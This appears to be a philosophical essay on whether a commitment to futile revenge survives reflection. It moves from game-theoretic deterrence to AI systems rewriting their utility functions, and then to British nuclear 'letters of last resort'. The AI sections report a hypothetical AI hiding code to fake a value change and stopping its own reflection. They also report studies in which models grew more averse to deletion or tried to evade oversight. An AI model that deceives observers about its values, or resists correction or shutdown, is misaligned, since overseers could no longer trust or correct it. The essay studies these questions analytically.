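Kavka argued that a decent defender can try to corrupt itself and keep bluffing as a fallback. He was answering the objection that bluffing is more promising because the attempt will probably fail. If the attacker in the two-move game would see through any bluff but recognise a real change, an attempt with only a 10% chance of success would raise the defender's expected payoff by 4.88, a tenth of what the commitment is worth. The objection also doesn't apply to a defender that is already vengeful, as Kavka thought the nuclear powers might be. He concluded that it could be wrong for such a defender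 to reform itself.

He noticed that in these cases people, oddly, tend to admire most the agent who sincerely tries to corrupt himself to prevent a disaster but fails because he is too virtuous.

### Wanting revenge because it is useful to want it

Kavka saw this change as a loss of virtue, but MacIntosh thought rationality requires it. In *Preference's Progress*, MacIntosh (1991) proposed that a set of preferences is rational if adopting a different set would not satisfy the original set better. The defender's original preferences in the two-move game fail this test because, judged by those preferences, keeping them gives the defender −50, while replacing them with vengeful ones gives it an expected −1.2. The vengeful preferences pass the test even after an attack, since the defender now wants to retaliate.

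MacIntosh compared this to a gift that you badly want but can have only if you come to want very badly not to have it. You should change your preference if you want only to own the gift, but not if you also want to enjoy owning it.

A hypnotist or a pill might change an agent's desires, but MacIntosh later argued that a fully rational agent would need neither. Its desires would change by themselves once it saw that the change would serve the desires it already had, just as its beliefs change when it gets new evidence.

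The comparison with belief is not very convincing. Evidence changes a belief by bearing on whether it is true, but the usefulness of wanting revenge has no bearing on whether revenge is worth having. MacIntosh can reply that, on the view of desire he shares with Gauthier, an end is worth pursuing only because somebody wants it, so the new desire can't be mistaken. This reply removes an objection to the change of desire, but it doesn't show that reasoning alone could produce the change, or that the new desire would last once the defender remembered the reason for acquiring it.

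MacIntosh made the new desire fairly narrow. The defender still wants to minimise all harms except those it must inflict to carry out a deterrent threat, so it need not become "a total monster". As under Gauthier's 1984 theory, it also has no reason to retaliate if it discovers that nothing could have deterred the attacker.

This exception could matter a great deal, because an attack is evidence that the attacker could not have been deterred. Suppose that one potential attacker in a hundred will attack whatever the defender does, and that each of the others has a 1% chance of attacking by mistake. The overall chance of an attack is then about 2%, as in the example. But after an attack, it is about as likely as not that the defender is facing someone it could never have deterred, and the attacker would have every reason to claim that this is so.

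### Anger as a guarantee

People seldom have to design a desire for revenge, because they get angry. The economists Jack Hirshleifer, in *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises* (1987), and Robert Frank, in *Passions Within Reason* (1988), argued that anger can benefit people by making their threats believable. In one of Frank's examples, a man owns a $200 briefcase that an acquaintance would like to steal. Going to court to get it back would cost the owner $300 in lost earnings. If the owner cares only about money, the thief can expect to get away with it. But if the thief knows the owner would be furious enough to go to court anyway, the briefcase is safe and the owner never loses the $300.

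Hirshleifer distinguished anger, which depends on what the other person has done, from malevolence, which doesn't. In the two-move game, a malevolent defender might value each point that the attacker loses at 0.3. Retaliation takes 50 points from the attacker, which is worth 15 to this defender, so it would willingly give up 10 to retaliate. An angry defender strikes only when provoked, but this one would be just as willing to give up 10 to inflict the same loss on someone who had left it alone. Staying peaceful would not make its opponent any safer, so the threat would no longer deter.

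Anger must also be visible to deter. Frank thought people can often recognise it because an angry person has limited control over their face and voice, which makes strong feelings hard to fake.

This work explains how a taste for revenge can benefit those who have it, but it is weaker evidence about an agent that chooses to acquire one. People already have a tendency to get angry, and don't normally adopt it for its deterrent value. While they are angry, revenge seems worthwhile to them for reasons unrelated to deterrence.

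### Rewarding revenge or penalising restraint

An AI system might be able to edit its values directly. Its designers or the system itself could write them as a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how desirable it is. In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) predicted that capable systems would usually protect this function, because changing it could make them work against all their current goals. For example, a system that loved books would avoid adopting the goal of burning them.

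He allowed a few exceptions, one of which he credited to Carl Shulman. A system in a conflict might add a term that values retribution against anyone who has harmed it, even when retribution harms its other interests, and then reveal the change to its opponent.

Omohundro's term works like a bonus for retaliating. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) instead suggests a penalty, in which the AI gives itself "significant disutility" for failing to keep its word. The table shows how bonuses and penalties of different sizes would change how much the defender values each outcome in the two-move game. The defender values peace at 0 in every case.

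| Added term | Attack, no retaliation | Attack, then retaliation | Would it retaliate? | Does it still prefer peace? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −50 | −60 | No | Yes |
| Bonus of 5 | −50 | −55 | No | Yes |
| Bonus of 15 | −50 | −45 | Yes | Yes |
| Bonus of 70 | −50 | +10 | Yes | No |
| Penalty of 5 | −55 | −60 | No | Yes |
| Penalty of 15 | −65 | −60 | Yes | Yes |
| Penalty of 70 | −120 | −60 | Yes | Yes |

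Like a penalty that an outsider collects, a bonus for retaliating or a penalty for failing to retaliate must exceed 10 to make the threat credible. A bonus must also stay below 60. Above that, the defender would rather be attacked and retaliate than be left in peace, so it would have a reason to provoke an attack. A penalty has no such upper limit, because a defender that retaliates never incurs it, and an attack followed by retaliation is still worth −60 to the defender.

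After an attack, a bonus and a penalty of the same size have the same effect. With either at 15, the defender prefers retaliating to doing nothing by 5. Before an attack, they affect its choices differently, because a bonus makes the defender mind being attacked less. Suppose a business venture would bring in 1 but raise the chance of an attack by two percentage points. A defender with a penalty of 15 counts the extra risk as a loss of 1.2 and turns the venture down, while one with a bonus of 15 counts it as a loss of only 0.9 and goes ahead, which is a mistake by its original goals. The defender with the bonus would also spend too little on preventing attacks. A bonus of 50 would make it much more careless, because it would then value an avenged attack at −10.

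The penalty has a different side-effect. If an attack left the defender unable to strike back, the outcome would be worth −65 to it instead of −50, so its enemies would have a new way to hurt it. The defender could avoid this by applying the penalty only when it could retaliate and chose not to.

A term only slightly larger than 10 may not deter an attack if the two sides can bargain afterward. A defender with a term of 15 would accept any payment above 5 to call off the retaliation. An attacker that bargained hard could pay just over 5 and keep almost half of its gain of 10. The term has to exceed 20 to make attacking unprofitable even for the best bargainer, because the attacker would then have to pay more than it gained.

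But a large term makes the defender more willing to act on weak evidence. Suppose the defender receives an uncertain report of an attack, and striking someone who hadn't attacked would lower its payoff by 40. With a term of 15, it would strike only if it thought the report more than 89% likely to be true. That threshold falls to 50% with a term of 50, and to 4% with a term of 1,000. The table doesn't show this danger because the two-move game has no false alarms.

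### Whether an attacker would believe the change

Miller and colleagues think an AI would want to change its utility function mostly when three conditions hold: it expects the change to serve its current utility function, it cares how other agents will treat it, and those agents can at least partly observe its utility function. The defender in the hard case meets the first two conditions, and it meets the third if the attacker can see the new term. An AI that quickly became the most powerful agent in existence would probably keep its goals unchanged, because it would have little reason to care how others treated it.

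Omohundro expected such changes to be unusual. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a page on his Self-Aware Systems site, describes the situations that call for them as "rare and artificial", though its examples include a defeated system that accepts new goals to avoid destruction. Miller and colleagues expect any AI that has to take other agents into account to make changes of this kind. They also think a more intelligent AI would see more to gain from such changes because it would understand game theory better. This sets the proposal apart from many other ways of keeping a commitment, which become less secure as the defender becomes more capable.

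An AI could let others observe its goals by showing them its code. If it wanted to keep the rest of its code private, it and other AIs could agree to use a program that inspected each of them and reported only their utility functions. It could also rewrite itself to make its goals easier to read. Even without its cooperation, others could learn something about its values from its actions, because acting against those values to mislead people would mean giving up some of what it valued.

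Pretending to have changed would be better still if it worked. Like any successful bluff, it would save the defender 0.2 by its original goals, but the defender would lose 49 if the attacker saw through it. A real change is therefore the better choice if the chance of detection is above about 0.4%, and in the hard case the chance is far higher. But the attacker may not know how confident the defender is of deceiving it, and Miller and colleagues expect agents in the attacker's position to demand evidence that is hard to fake.

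A more cunning defender could sincerely change its goals but hide a program that would later restore the old ones. It would then pass any test of its current goals. When the program ran, the defender would want revenge and object to losing that desire, so the program would have to work against its will. Miller and colleagues expect an AI that suspected its past self of this trick to spend resources searching its own code. Other agents would have the same suspicion, which makes even an honest change less useful.

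An AI's ability to edit its utility function again also weakens trust by making a bad reputation less harmful to it. People who break their word in public usually suffer for it because a lost reputation is hard to rebuild, but an AI could break its word and then edit its utility function so that people would believe its next promise. Others would therefore have less reason to rely on its wish to protect a good reputation. Once people know that an AI can make itself honest, its failure to do so also looks suspicious. Miller and colleagues compare this to having a spell that would force you to tell the truth. If everyone knew you could cast it, refusing to do so on a first date or at a criminal trial would count against you.

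An agent that changes its goals more than once can also end up with goals its original self would have hated. In an example from the same paper, an AI that wants only paperclips and one that wants only thumbtacks form an alliance, and each adopts the goal of making both. They then meet a powerful AI that loves thumbtacks, detests paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its goals. They agree, because by their shared goals the extra thumbtacks outweigh the loss of every paperclip. The AI that once wanted only paperclips now hates them, although each change looked like an improvement at the time.

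An attacker could put similar pressure on a vengeful defender. A defender with a penalty of 15 values retaliating only 5 more than holding back. After the attack, the attacker could threaten it with a further loss of more than 5 unless it deleted the penalty, and judging by its current values, the defender should agree.

Miller and colleagues suggest that the paperclip maker could have protected itself by including in its new utility function an extremely large penalty for any further change that would be a loss by its original goals. This safeguard would not preserve a deterrent commitment, because deleting the desire for revenge after an attack is a gain by the defender's original goals and so would not be penalized. The defender would need a safeguard that protected the desire for revenge itself, even when keeping that desire worked against the goals it was meant to serve.

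### What the original goals stand to lose

If deterrence fails, the change leaves the defender 10 worse off by its original goals, and more if retaliation does more harm than it expected. Suppose that by the time of an attack, retaliating would make things worse by 40 instead of 10. A defender that values retaliation at 15 would hold back, but one that values it at 50 would retaliate and end up at −90 by its original goals.

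A defender bound by a lock might be relieved if the lock failed, but one that has come to want revenge will use its abilities to get it. Omohundro warned that an intelligent system treats any barrier to its goals as a problem to solve. He meant barriers that people put up to stop a system from improving itself, but a system that wanted revenge would treat attempts to stop it from retaliating the same way.

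The desire for retribution could also spread to cases the defender never meant it to cover. A system that values retribution against those who harm it needs some definition of harm. Miller and colleagues found a similar difficulty with an AI that gives itself a strong aversion to giving in to blackmail. It would have to distinguish blackmail from hard bargaining, such as a partner who won't accept less than $80 of a shared $100, and from ordinary trade, such as a barista who won't hand over a coffee until the customer has paid. If it mistook ordinary trade for blackmail, it would refuse to buy coffee, whereas a vengeful system that made the same mistake might attack the barista.

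Valuing retaliation for its own sake helps an agent most when the other side doesn't do the same. Suppose two agents are splitting $100. If one would find anything below $80 unbearable, the other will probably let it have the $80. If both feel this way, they get nothing. Two vengeful agents could likewise get into a long feud, each avenging the other's last act of revenge.

Competition might lead agents to value retaliation even more. Blackmailers prefer victims who have little desire for revenge that would also hurt the victims themselves, so each agent has a reason to be slightly more vengeful than its neighbours. Miller and colleagues imagined many AIs with the same technology competing for the resources they need to survive. The AIs have no way to limit the competition, and falling slightly behind is fatal. Each AI would have to give more and more weight to whatever made others treat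 it well, until its original goals counted for almost nothing. Miller and colleagues thought that these AIs might all end up with nearly the same utility function. But they also described a case in which aggressive agents do well against passive ones and badly against each other, so both kinds survive.

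## Whether a value adopted for its usefulness survives knowledge of its origin

A defender that has given itself a desire for revenge will normally remember doing so. After an attack it wants to retaliate, but it also knows that it once had no such desire and adopted it only to prevent the attack that has now happened. If it can still edit its values, it can consider whether to keep the desire.

For the defender with a penalty of 15 for failing to retaliate, retaliating is now worth −60 and doing nothing is worth −65. If it deleted the penalty, it would do nothing, which is worth −65 by the values it has while deciding. Deleting the penalty therefore looks like a loss of 5, though by the defender's original values it would be a gain of 10.

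### Why an agent tends to keep the goals it has

The same reasoning lies behind Omohundro's prediction that capable systems will usually protect their goals. Miller and colleagues point out that an agent considering a new goal can judge it only by the standard of its current one. This protects the agent's current goal however the agent acquired it, including a desire for revenge acquired last week.

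*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proved a version of this for an agent that modifies itself only when it strictly gains by doing so. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues proved a stronger version without this restriction. At every step in their model, the agent chooses both an action in the world and the utility function or decision rule it will use at the next step. They compared three ways such an agent might judge its future. The table applies them to a defender that has just been attacked and can keep its penalty of 15 or delete it.

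| Type of agent | How it judges the future | Value of keeping the penalty | Value of deleting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the utility function it will have then | −60 | −50 |
| Ignorant | By its present utility function, assuming that the change won't affect its actions | −60 | −60 |
| Realistic | By its present utility function, foreseeing how the change will affect its actions | −60 | −65 |

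The hedonistic defender deletes the penalty, and would do even better by adopting a utility function that gives every outcome the highest possible score. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, a chess program finds a bug that lets it make this change, and then it no longer needs to win. The ignorant defender sees no difference between keeping the penalty and deleting it, so it might delete it by accident. Only the realistic defender has a reason to keep the penalty.

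Everitt and colleagues proved that if a realistic agent begins by choosing optimally, all its later versions will also act optimally by the utility function it began with. It may still make harmless changes, such as rewriting itself to compute faster. For the defender, the relevant starting point is after it has acquired the desire for revenge.

The proof assumes that what happens in the world depends on the agent's outward actions, not on its internal changes. The theorem therefore doesn't apply before an attack if the attacker can read the defender's code, because the attacker will respond to a change in the defender's values and the defender can gain from that response. After an attack in the hard case, nobody is left to respond, so the assumption is reasonable again. An agent can therefore have good reason to adopt the desire and, by the same standard, good reason not to remove it afterwards.

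The theorem also assumes that the agent knows what each modification would do, and it doesn't cover modifications made by other people. It applies only to situations that the agent's own choices could lead to. But within those it allows for anything the outside world might do, so it can apply even if the defender thought an attack very unlikely.

### Whether giving up a goal is irrational

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Suppose the defender deletes its desire for revenge and then doesn't retaliate. It hasn't yet failed to retaliate when it deletes the desire, and afterwards it no longer wants to. It never fails to take the means to a goal it has at the time, so they think it has done nothing irrational.

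A critic in an online discussion of the paper replied with the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button to keep it. The critic argues that if she doesn't press the button, she makes her mistake on the first day, when she still wants the wall to be blue and knowingly gives up the goal she needs to finish painting it. Southan and colleagues answer that rationality doesn't forbid people from setting themselves up to fail at a goal they will no longer have.

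Their answer is more convincing for some desires than for others. Someone who wants cake whenever a friend offers it loses nothing by ceasing to want it, because cake mattered only while they had the appetite. Marian, by contrast, wants the wall to be blue whatever she later feels about it. A defender's desire for revenge could be of either kind, depending on how the defender wrote the penalty. If the penalty applies only when the defender fails to retaliate while still wanting to, deleting the desire also removes the penalty, and the defender can get −50 even by its present values. If the penalty applies to any failure to retaliate, deleting the desire still leads to −65, so a defender that wants its threat to last needs this second wording.

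Southan and colleagues accept that keeping a goal usually helps an agent achieve it, and they don't predict that AI systems will abandon their goals. Their argument doesn't contradict the theorem about realistic agents, because those agents, by definition, judge the future by their current goals. But they show that this way of judging has to be assumed separately, because it doesn't follow from having a goal.

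### A desire at odds with the others

Everitt and colleagues gave their agent a single utility function, which ranks every outcome. In *Devil's bargains and the real world*, Lewis considered an agent with many desires and observed that acting on an implanted desire may not serve the others.

He didn't explain what it takes for desires to cohere. It can't just be a matter of strength, or any desire would cohere with the rest if it were strong enough. A penalty of 15 outweighs a loss of 10 from retaliating, yet everything else the defender cares about still counts against retaliating. It seems better to say that desires cohere when they support one another. Before the attack, the defender's other desires supported having the desire for revenge, because it kept the attacker away. After the attack, they support neither having it nor acting on it.

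Human vengefulness often fits better with a person's other desires. Someone who wants to avenge a friend wants to because they care about the friend. Lewis thought that a real deterrer would be less likely to corrupt itself than to put off improving itself, keeping the vengefulness it already had because that was useful. Once deterrence fails, such a deterrer no longer has that reason to put off improving itself, but its loyalties may still support its desire for revenge. A term that an AI system has added to its utility function has no such support unless the system also changes much else.

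Under MacIntosh's proposal, the defender would make these larger changes by revising its entire preference ranking. MacIntosh (1989), in *Two Gauthiers?*, applied the same idea to prisoners who would each serve less time if both cooperated than if both betrayed, though each does better by betraying the other. The prisoners should come to care most about cooperating with people who share this preference, and only then about getting a short sentence.

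MacIntosh's prisoner still wants a short sentence, but ranks that wish lower. Similarly, a defender could put revenge first and still dislike its consequences. It would then have a settled answer about which matters more, which was missing in Lewis's case. But if the defender remembers choosing this ranking to influence someone else, it may wonder why it should treat the answer as settled.

### What a value's origin can show

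If you learned that a hypnotist had made you believe your bank was about to fail, you should doubt the belief, because you would hold it whether or not the bank was in trouble. Learning the origin removes your reason for confidence but doesn't refute the belief, since the bank might still be about to fail. A defender can try the same argument on its desire for revenge. It would want revenge whether or not revenge was worth having, because the process that produced the desire was aimed at deterrence.

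The strength of this argument depends on whether a value can be mistaken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) reports the view that practical rationality consists only in adopting suitable means to one's ends. On that view, as on MacIntosh's, the desire for revenge can't be mistaken, so its history doesn't count against it. But if an end can be worth pursuing or not regardless of what the agent wants, the defender has learned that its desire is no evidence that revenge is worth pursuing.

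The argument can easily discredit too many values. An AI system's original goals may also come from a process that had nothing to do with their worth, such as training by a company that found them profitable, and people's values come partly from upbringing and evolution. If a useful origin were enough to discredit a value, the defender might have to give up the goals that made it want to deter attacks. Many people also take up running on a doctor's advice and keep at it for pleasure after they recover, and the way they came to enjoy it gives them no reason to stop.

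The runner, though, has come to enjoy running, which is a reason to run that doesn't depend on the doctor. The defender has found nothing good about revenge since acquiring the desire for it. It remembers why it wanted to have the desire, but that reason is gone. So the origin matters less as a flaw in the desire than because the defender, when it examines the desire, finds no other reason for it.

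The defender could still endorse the desire without any further reason, or disown it. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt contrasted an addict who is glad to act on a craving with one who may also take the drug but regards the craving as something to overcome. *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* (Fleig-Goldstein, 2026) uses a related distinction from the philosopher Akeel Bilgrami, for whom being committed to something takes more than a tendency to do it. One must also be ready to criticise oneself for falling short. A tendency to acquire the tendency isn't enough either, since a person who could easily become an addict isn't thereby committed to taking drugs.

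By this test, a defender that reproached itself for hesitating to retaliate would be committed to revenge, while one that felt relieved at hesitating would merely have the urge. We can't tell which is true of a defender from the fact that it chose to desire revenge, because it made that choice hoping never to act on the desire.

### Three defenders after a failed threat

These arguments lead to different results for agents that hold the new value in different ways.

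| Defender | What it does after the threat has failed | Effect of remembering the value's origin |
|---|---|---|
| Has only the new utility function | Retaliates | None |
| Holds the new value beside its old ones | Retaliates if it follows the stronger desire, and does nothing if it asks what its desires support as a whole | May lead it to disown the desire |
| Is uncertain what it ought to value | Retaliates only if it is confident enough that failing to would be bad | Lowers its confidence |

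A defender that has only the new utility function may still give weight to everything it used to care about, but its only standard for judging anything now includes the penalty. It can describe the penalty's history accurately and see no reason in that history to prefer a utility of −65 to one of −60. Its desire survives reflection, if reflection means thinking carefully with the values one has.

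A defender that holds the new value alongside its old ones has no such fixed standard, so it has to decide how to weigh them. If it checks whether its other desires support the new one, as Lewis's objection suggests, it will find that they don't and will probably remove it. An attacker that knew this would not take the new desire very seriously, however strong it was.

The uncertain defender treats its desires as evidence about what matters. Suppose it is 80% confident that failing to retaliate would be bad enough to deserve a penalty of 15. Its expected loss from not retaliating is then 12, which is more than the loss of 10 from retaliating, so it would retaliate. The expected loss exceeds 10 only while the defender is more than two-thirds confident. If thinking about where the desire came from reduces its confidence to 50%, the expected loss falls to 7.5 and it does not retaliate.

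Before an attack, this defender might therefore want to stop itself from thinking any further. Everitt and colleagues observe that a realistic agent whose utility function changes as it learns about values will want to turn itself into one that no longer learns. That would keep the threat believable, but only by preventing reflection that might end the desire.

Designers may instead want an agent that lets them change its values. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way to give an agent a goal that makes it accept updates. The agent does whatever best serves its original goal, on the condition that it accepts updates. A vengeful defender built this way would let its owners delete its desire for revenge after an attack. The owners would usually want to, so the attacker would have little to fear unless the attack left them unable to send the update.

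### A hidden return to the old values

A defender that would never choose to give up its desire for revenge can still lose it if, as Miller and colleagues imagined, its earlier self hid a program to restore its old values. If nobody could detect the program, the earlier self would ideally set it to run as soon as an attack happened, because the desire for revenge could do no more good after that.

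The new self can't rule this out by checking its memories, because the old self may have given it false ones. In a story by Miller and colleagues, an AI that suspects this considers destroying itself to be safe, but decides the risk is too small.

The defender with a penalty of 15 has little reason to search before an attack. Reverting would leave it 5 worse off by its new values, but only if an attack came. At a 2% chance of attack, removing a program it knew was there would therefore be worth at most 0.1. If it thought there was only a one in ten chance of such a program, a thorough search would be worth 0.01. Once the attack has happened, removing the program would be worth the full 5, but the program may already have run.

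A defender that reverts in this way has its old values again and no reason to retaliate, without having considered revenge and rejected it. An attacker must therefore ask whether the desire to retaliate will still be there after an attack, as well as whether the defender would choose to keep it.

### How stable AI models' values are

One way to study this in AI models is to remove the practical reason for a preference and see whether the preference remains. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) did this with a game in which models traded off their performance against outcomes such as losing computing power or being deleted. If a model avoided these outcomes only because they would hurt it in later rounds, its aversion should weaken in the final round. GPT-4o became less averse to losing computing power but more sensitive to oversight. Gemini 2.5 Pro's aversions persisted, and its aversion to deletion grew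 slightly stronger.

This suggests that some models' preferences don't depend only on how useful those preferences are, much as a desire for revenge would have to persist after it could no longer deter anyone. But training may have given the models these aversions directly, not as a means to something else. If so, the final round didn't remove the reason the models acquired them.

Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, came closer to testing an argument from origins. They pressed models to give up well-established facts but offered no evidence against them. In one conversation, they got GPT-4o to admit that its convictions were only statistical outputs of its training data, then argued that it couldn't be sure about the moon landings. GPT-4o ended up calling it "reasonable" to accept the claim that the landings were fake. Some models from February 2026 resisted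 kinds of pressure that had worked on models from October 2025, but Sokol and colleagues still found ways to make models give up or suspend belief in the facts they tested.

The argument that swayed GPT-4o was a bad one, because a belief that comes from training on good evidence can be reliable. A vengeful defender would face a better argument, about a value rather than a belief. A more capable model might be better at telling the two arguments apart, so it could become harder to talk out of true beliefs without becoming more attached to useless desires.

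In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) gave six models an empty system prompt (the instructions a model receives before a conversation) and let them repeatedly rewrite and test it. Across 54 runs, clarity, curiosity and honesty appeared in most runs for every model. But in 22 runs, the model dropped at least one of four core groups of value words that it had included earlier. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cut one prompt from 269 words to eight, removing its explicit references to helpfulness and uncertainty.

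A model may keep a value after the word for it is removed from its prompt, because its training stays the same. The models Stroganov could check ended up closer to the values they had stated when simply asked than to those of any other model. GPT-4o rewrote one prompt about a hundred times, and the prompt kept stating the same core values. But in a sample of 20 of these changes, a blind judge showed no reliable preference between answers from the old and new versions. So the values may have recurred only because the models kept describing what training had already made them.

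Training can instil beliefs that last beyond the setting in which it took place. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) trained models in a single setting, where each played an ordinary person talking to a counsellor. The beliefs they acquired about themselves persisted in all 30 combinations of model and setting tested. Models trained to believe they were incapable said "I don't know" about 7 to 16 percentage points more often. By contrast, *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) found that prompts alone could shift most of the values it measured in two small open models, though a few, including power and tradition, were much harder to shift.

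A model's reasoning about its values also may not reliably predict what it will do. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) found that GPT-4o often mentioned values such as power and achievement in its reasoning but left them out of its final response, while it kept security and concern for others' welfare more consistently. A model might therefore endorse revenge in its reasoning without acting on it, or reject revenge and still retaliate. Models have also tried to evade oversight in experiments, but a model can resist correction without having examined where its values came from.

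## What nuclear governments have planned for useless retaliation

Political leaders' statements about retaliation may also be a poor guide to what they would do, and no government has ever had to retaliate for a nuclear attack. According to a British Academy chronology, the British prime minister Clement Attlee told a cabinet committee in August 1945, three weeks after Hiroshima, that Britain would answer an atomic bomb on London by dropping one on another large city. Once an enemy could destroy the government in a single attack, somebody had to decide who would order retaliation, and whether to order it when there was little left to protect.

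### The British letters of last resort

Each new British prime minister writes a letter telling the commanders of the country's four nuclear-armed submarines what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. Gower (2019), a retired rear admiral who was once the defence ministry's senior official for nuclear policy, describes the arrangement in *United Kingdom*. Only the prime minister can order a launch, but in a crisis they may name deputies who could decide if the prime minister were killed. The letter applies if the deputies are also dead or can't get an order through. Officials brief the prime minister on the options, but only the prime minister knows which one they chose.

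A submarine on patrol avoids transmitting because a signal could reveal its position, so the commander can't ask for instructions. Before opening the letter, the commander must complete a long series of checks. Arms Control Wonk (2007) reproduces an account in which one of the last is to check over several days whether BBC Radio 4's *Today* programme has gone off the air. British missiles have no electronic locks that need a code from the government, and Gower infers that each submarine carries everything needed to launch them. The commander would therefore have the means to retaliate and plenty of time to think about it.

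Published lists of the options differ on whether they include an order not to retaliate. Forces News' *The mysterious instructions to Britain's Trident-armed subs in case of nuclear apocalypse* gives four options: retaliate, don't retaliate, use your own judgement, or join the American or Australian forces. A list that the *Guardian* printed in 2016 has no order to hold back, and counts going to Australia as a separate option. The journalist Tom Pashby began trying to find out which list is right in early July 2026. Pashby reported in *Command options for PMs’ apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains not held* (2026) that the defence ministry had no documents on the options. A few weeks later, Pashby reported in *Cabinet Office declines to share information it holds about PM’s nuke orders* (2026) that the Cabinet Office does have information about them but refused to release it.

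Because the letter is secret, a prime minister deters nobody by writing "retaliate" in it. Deterrence comes from what the enemy thinks the letter might contain, and Gower points out that an enemy can't rule out retaliation "whatever the PM has written".

Suppose the attacker in the two-move game thinks that one in three prime ministers would order retaliation and that four in five commanders would obey. It then puts the chance of retaliation at about 27%, which is enough to deter it. Any single prime minister would do slightly better by ordering restraint, since the defender's expected payoff would be −1.0 instead of −1.2. But if the attacker realised that every prime minister would reason this way, it would no longer expect retaliation and would attack. So the letters work best if some prime ministers are not the kind of agent Kavka and Parfit call rational, or if the attacker can't be sure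 that they all are.

### What prime ministers and ministers have said

Two British politicians have said publicly what they would have done, and they disagree. Denis Healey, a defence secretary in the 1960s, was one of the people who would have decided whether to retaliate if the prime minister, Harold Wilson, had been killed. He told a BBC radio documentary in 2008 that he had needed to make others believe he would use the weapons, but the New Statesman quotes him as adding, "In practice I would have not." He explained that most of the people killed would have been innocent civilians. This was a bluff of the kind Kavka described, and it seems to have worked, or at least nobody tested it.

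James Callaghan, prime minister from 1976 to 1979, said in the same documentary that the weapons were valuable only as a deterrent, and that if they had to be used, the deterrent would have failed. He said he would still have used them if he had felt it was necessary, though he had "terrible doubts" about this and could never have forgiven himself if he had survived.

Callaghan said he would retaliate if he felt it was necessary, but he didn't explain what would make it so. He may have had in mind a war that Britain's allies were still fighting, in which a British strike could have done some good. If he meant that he would retaliate even when it was useless, then his commitment survives reflection, since he accepts that the threat has failed and expects to regret carrying it out. That would be a counterexample to Bratman's no-regret condition, under which he couldn't have formed a stable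 intention to retaliate.

Forces News also reports that John Major, Tony Blair and Gordon Brown told the BBC they had ordered their commanders never to fire on civilian targets, because doing so after an attack would be a futile act of vengeance. If true, this would be the best evidence that leaders drop the commitment when they think about it. But the *New Statesman* found the same claim in various online articles and had trouble tracing it. Nobody can check it against the letters either, because the defence ministry told Pashby that the navy keeps each letter only until a new one replaces it.

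Healey and Callaghan were both speaking decades later, when neither could affect what an enemy expected of them. But leaders in office have a reason to sound willing. In July 2016 an MP asked Theresa May, the new prime minister, whether she was prepared to authorise a nuclear strike that could kill 100,000 innocent people. She said yes, and argued that a deterrent is pointless unless others believe its owner would use it. That argument gave her a reason to say yes whatever she had decided to do, so her answer is very weak evidence of what she wrote in her letter.

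### Whether the public would retaliate

Members of the public have less reason to pretend. Shortly after May's answer, YouGov's *59% Brits would push red button* found that 60% of British adults would support retaliating for a nuclear attack on Britain and 21% would not. Asked what they would do as prime minister, 59% said they would retaliate and 23% said they wouldn't. YouGov's *Part three* found 54% support in 2022, with 64% among men and 45% among women. In 2024, YouGov's *Part five* found 55% in support, 22% opposed and 23% unsure. Opposition was highest among people aged 16 to 24, at 34%.

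In the same 2024 survey, only 6% thought it acceptable for Britain to use nuclear weapons first, so most supporters of retaliation seem to be responding to the attack rather than favouring nuclear weapons in general. Britons are also much less willing to retaliate for others. YouGov's *How should the West respond to Russia using nuclear weapons* found that only 7% of them thought a small Russian nuclear strike on a Ukrainian military target would justify a nuclear response, though that is also a much milder attack.

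In 2016, 66% thought May had been right to say she was prepared to launch a strike, so at least 7% of the sample approved of her answer without saying that they would retaliate themselves. Some of them may have thought, like Healey, that a leader should appear willing whether or not they are. But the two questions weren't quite comparable, because the MP hadn't asked May specifically about retaliation.

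None of these questions specified that retaliation would achieve nothing, so people who supported it may have expected it to prevent further attacks or win the war. A newer poll comes closer to that case. In June 2026, YouGov (2026) asked 8,029 adults which of the four traditional orders they would write in the letters, to be opened if a nuclear strike destroyed the British government. No answer was chosen by more than 33%, so at most a third chose to order retaliation, although more than half had supported it in the earlier polls. But respondents could also leave the decision to the commander or an ally, either of whom might still retaliate, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that people think retaliation is pointless once the government is gone.

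### Revenge as a motive

Some political scientists think the wish for revenge makes nuclear retaliation believable. Rose McDermott, Anthony Lopez and Peter Hatemi argued in *Blunt Not the Heart, Enrage It* (2017) that standard deterrence theory can't explain why a leader would retaliate after losing everything, but human psychology can. In their view, people evolved to want revenge because a reputation for taking it discouraged attacks. They want it even when it no longer benefits them, and others expect this of them. This is Frank's argument about the stolen briefcase applied to nuclear war.

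Experiments give some support to the idea that people want to punish whole populations. Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), asked Americans to imagine a war that began with an Iranian attack on an American ship. About 60% approved of a nuclear strike on an Iranian city to end the war and save 20,000 American soldiers, even when it would kill two million civilians. People who supported the death penalty were more likely to favour the strike, which suggests that a wish for retribution played a part. But the strike was meant to end the war, so the experiment can't show how many would have approved of it as revenge alone.

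The evidence also comes from ordinary people answering questions in safety. A submarine commander would have lost family and friends, which might make revenge far more attractive, but would also have had days of checks to calm down. As with Frank's angry owner, a leader who retaliates after being vengeful all along doesn't show that a commitment adopted only to deter can last.

### Kissinger's warning to the allies

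During the Cold War the United States promised to use nuclear weapons, if necessary, to defend Western Europe. If the Soviet Union had invaded anyway, keeping the promise could have led to the destruction of American cities. In September 1979 Henry Kissinger, secretary of state until 1977, told a conference on NATO in Brussels that it was absurd to base Western strategy on "the threat of mutual suicide", according to an excerpt printed by Time. He advised the allies to stop asking for more strategic assurances. He said the United States could not possibly mean them, and that if it did, it should not want to carry them out, because that would risk destroying civilisation.

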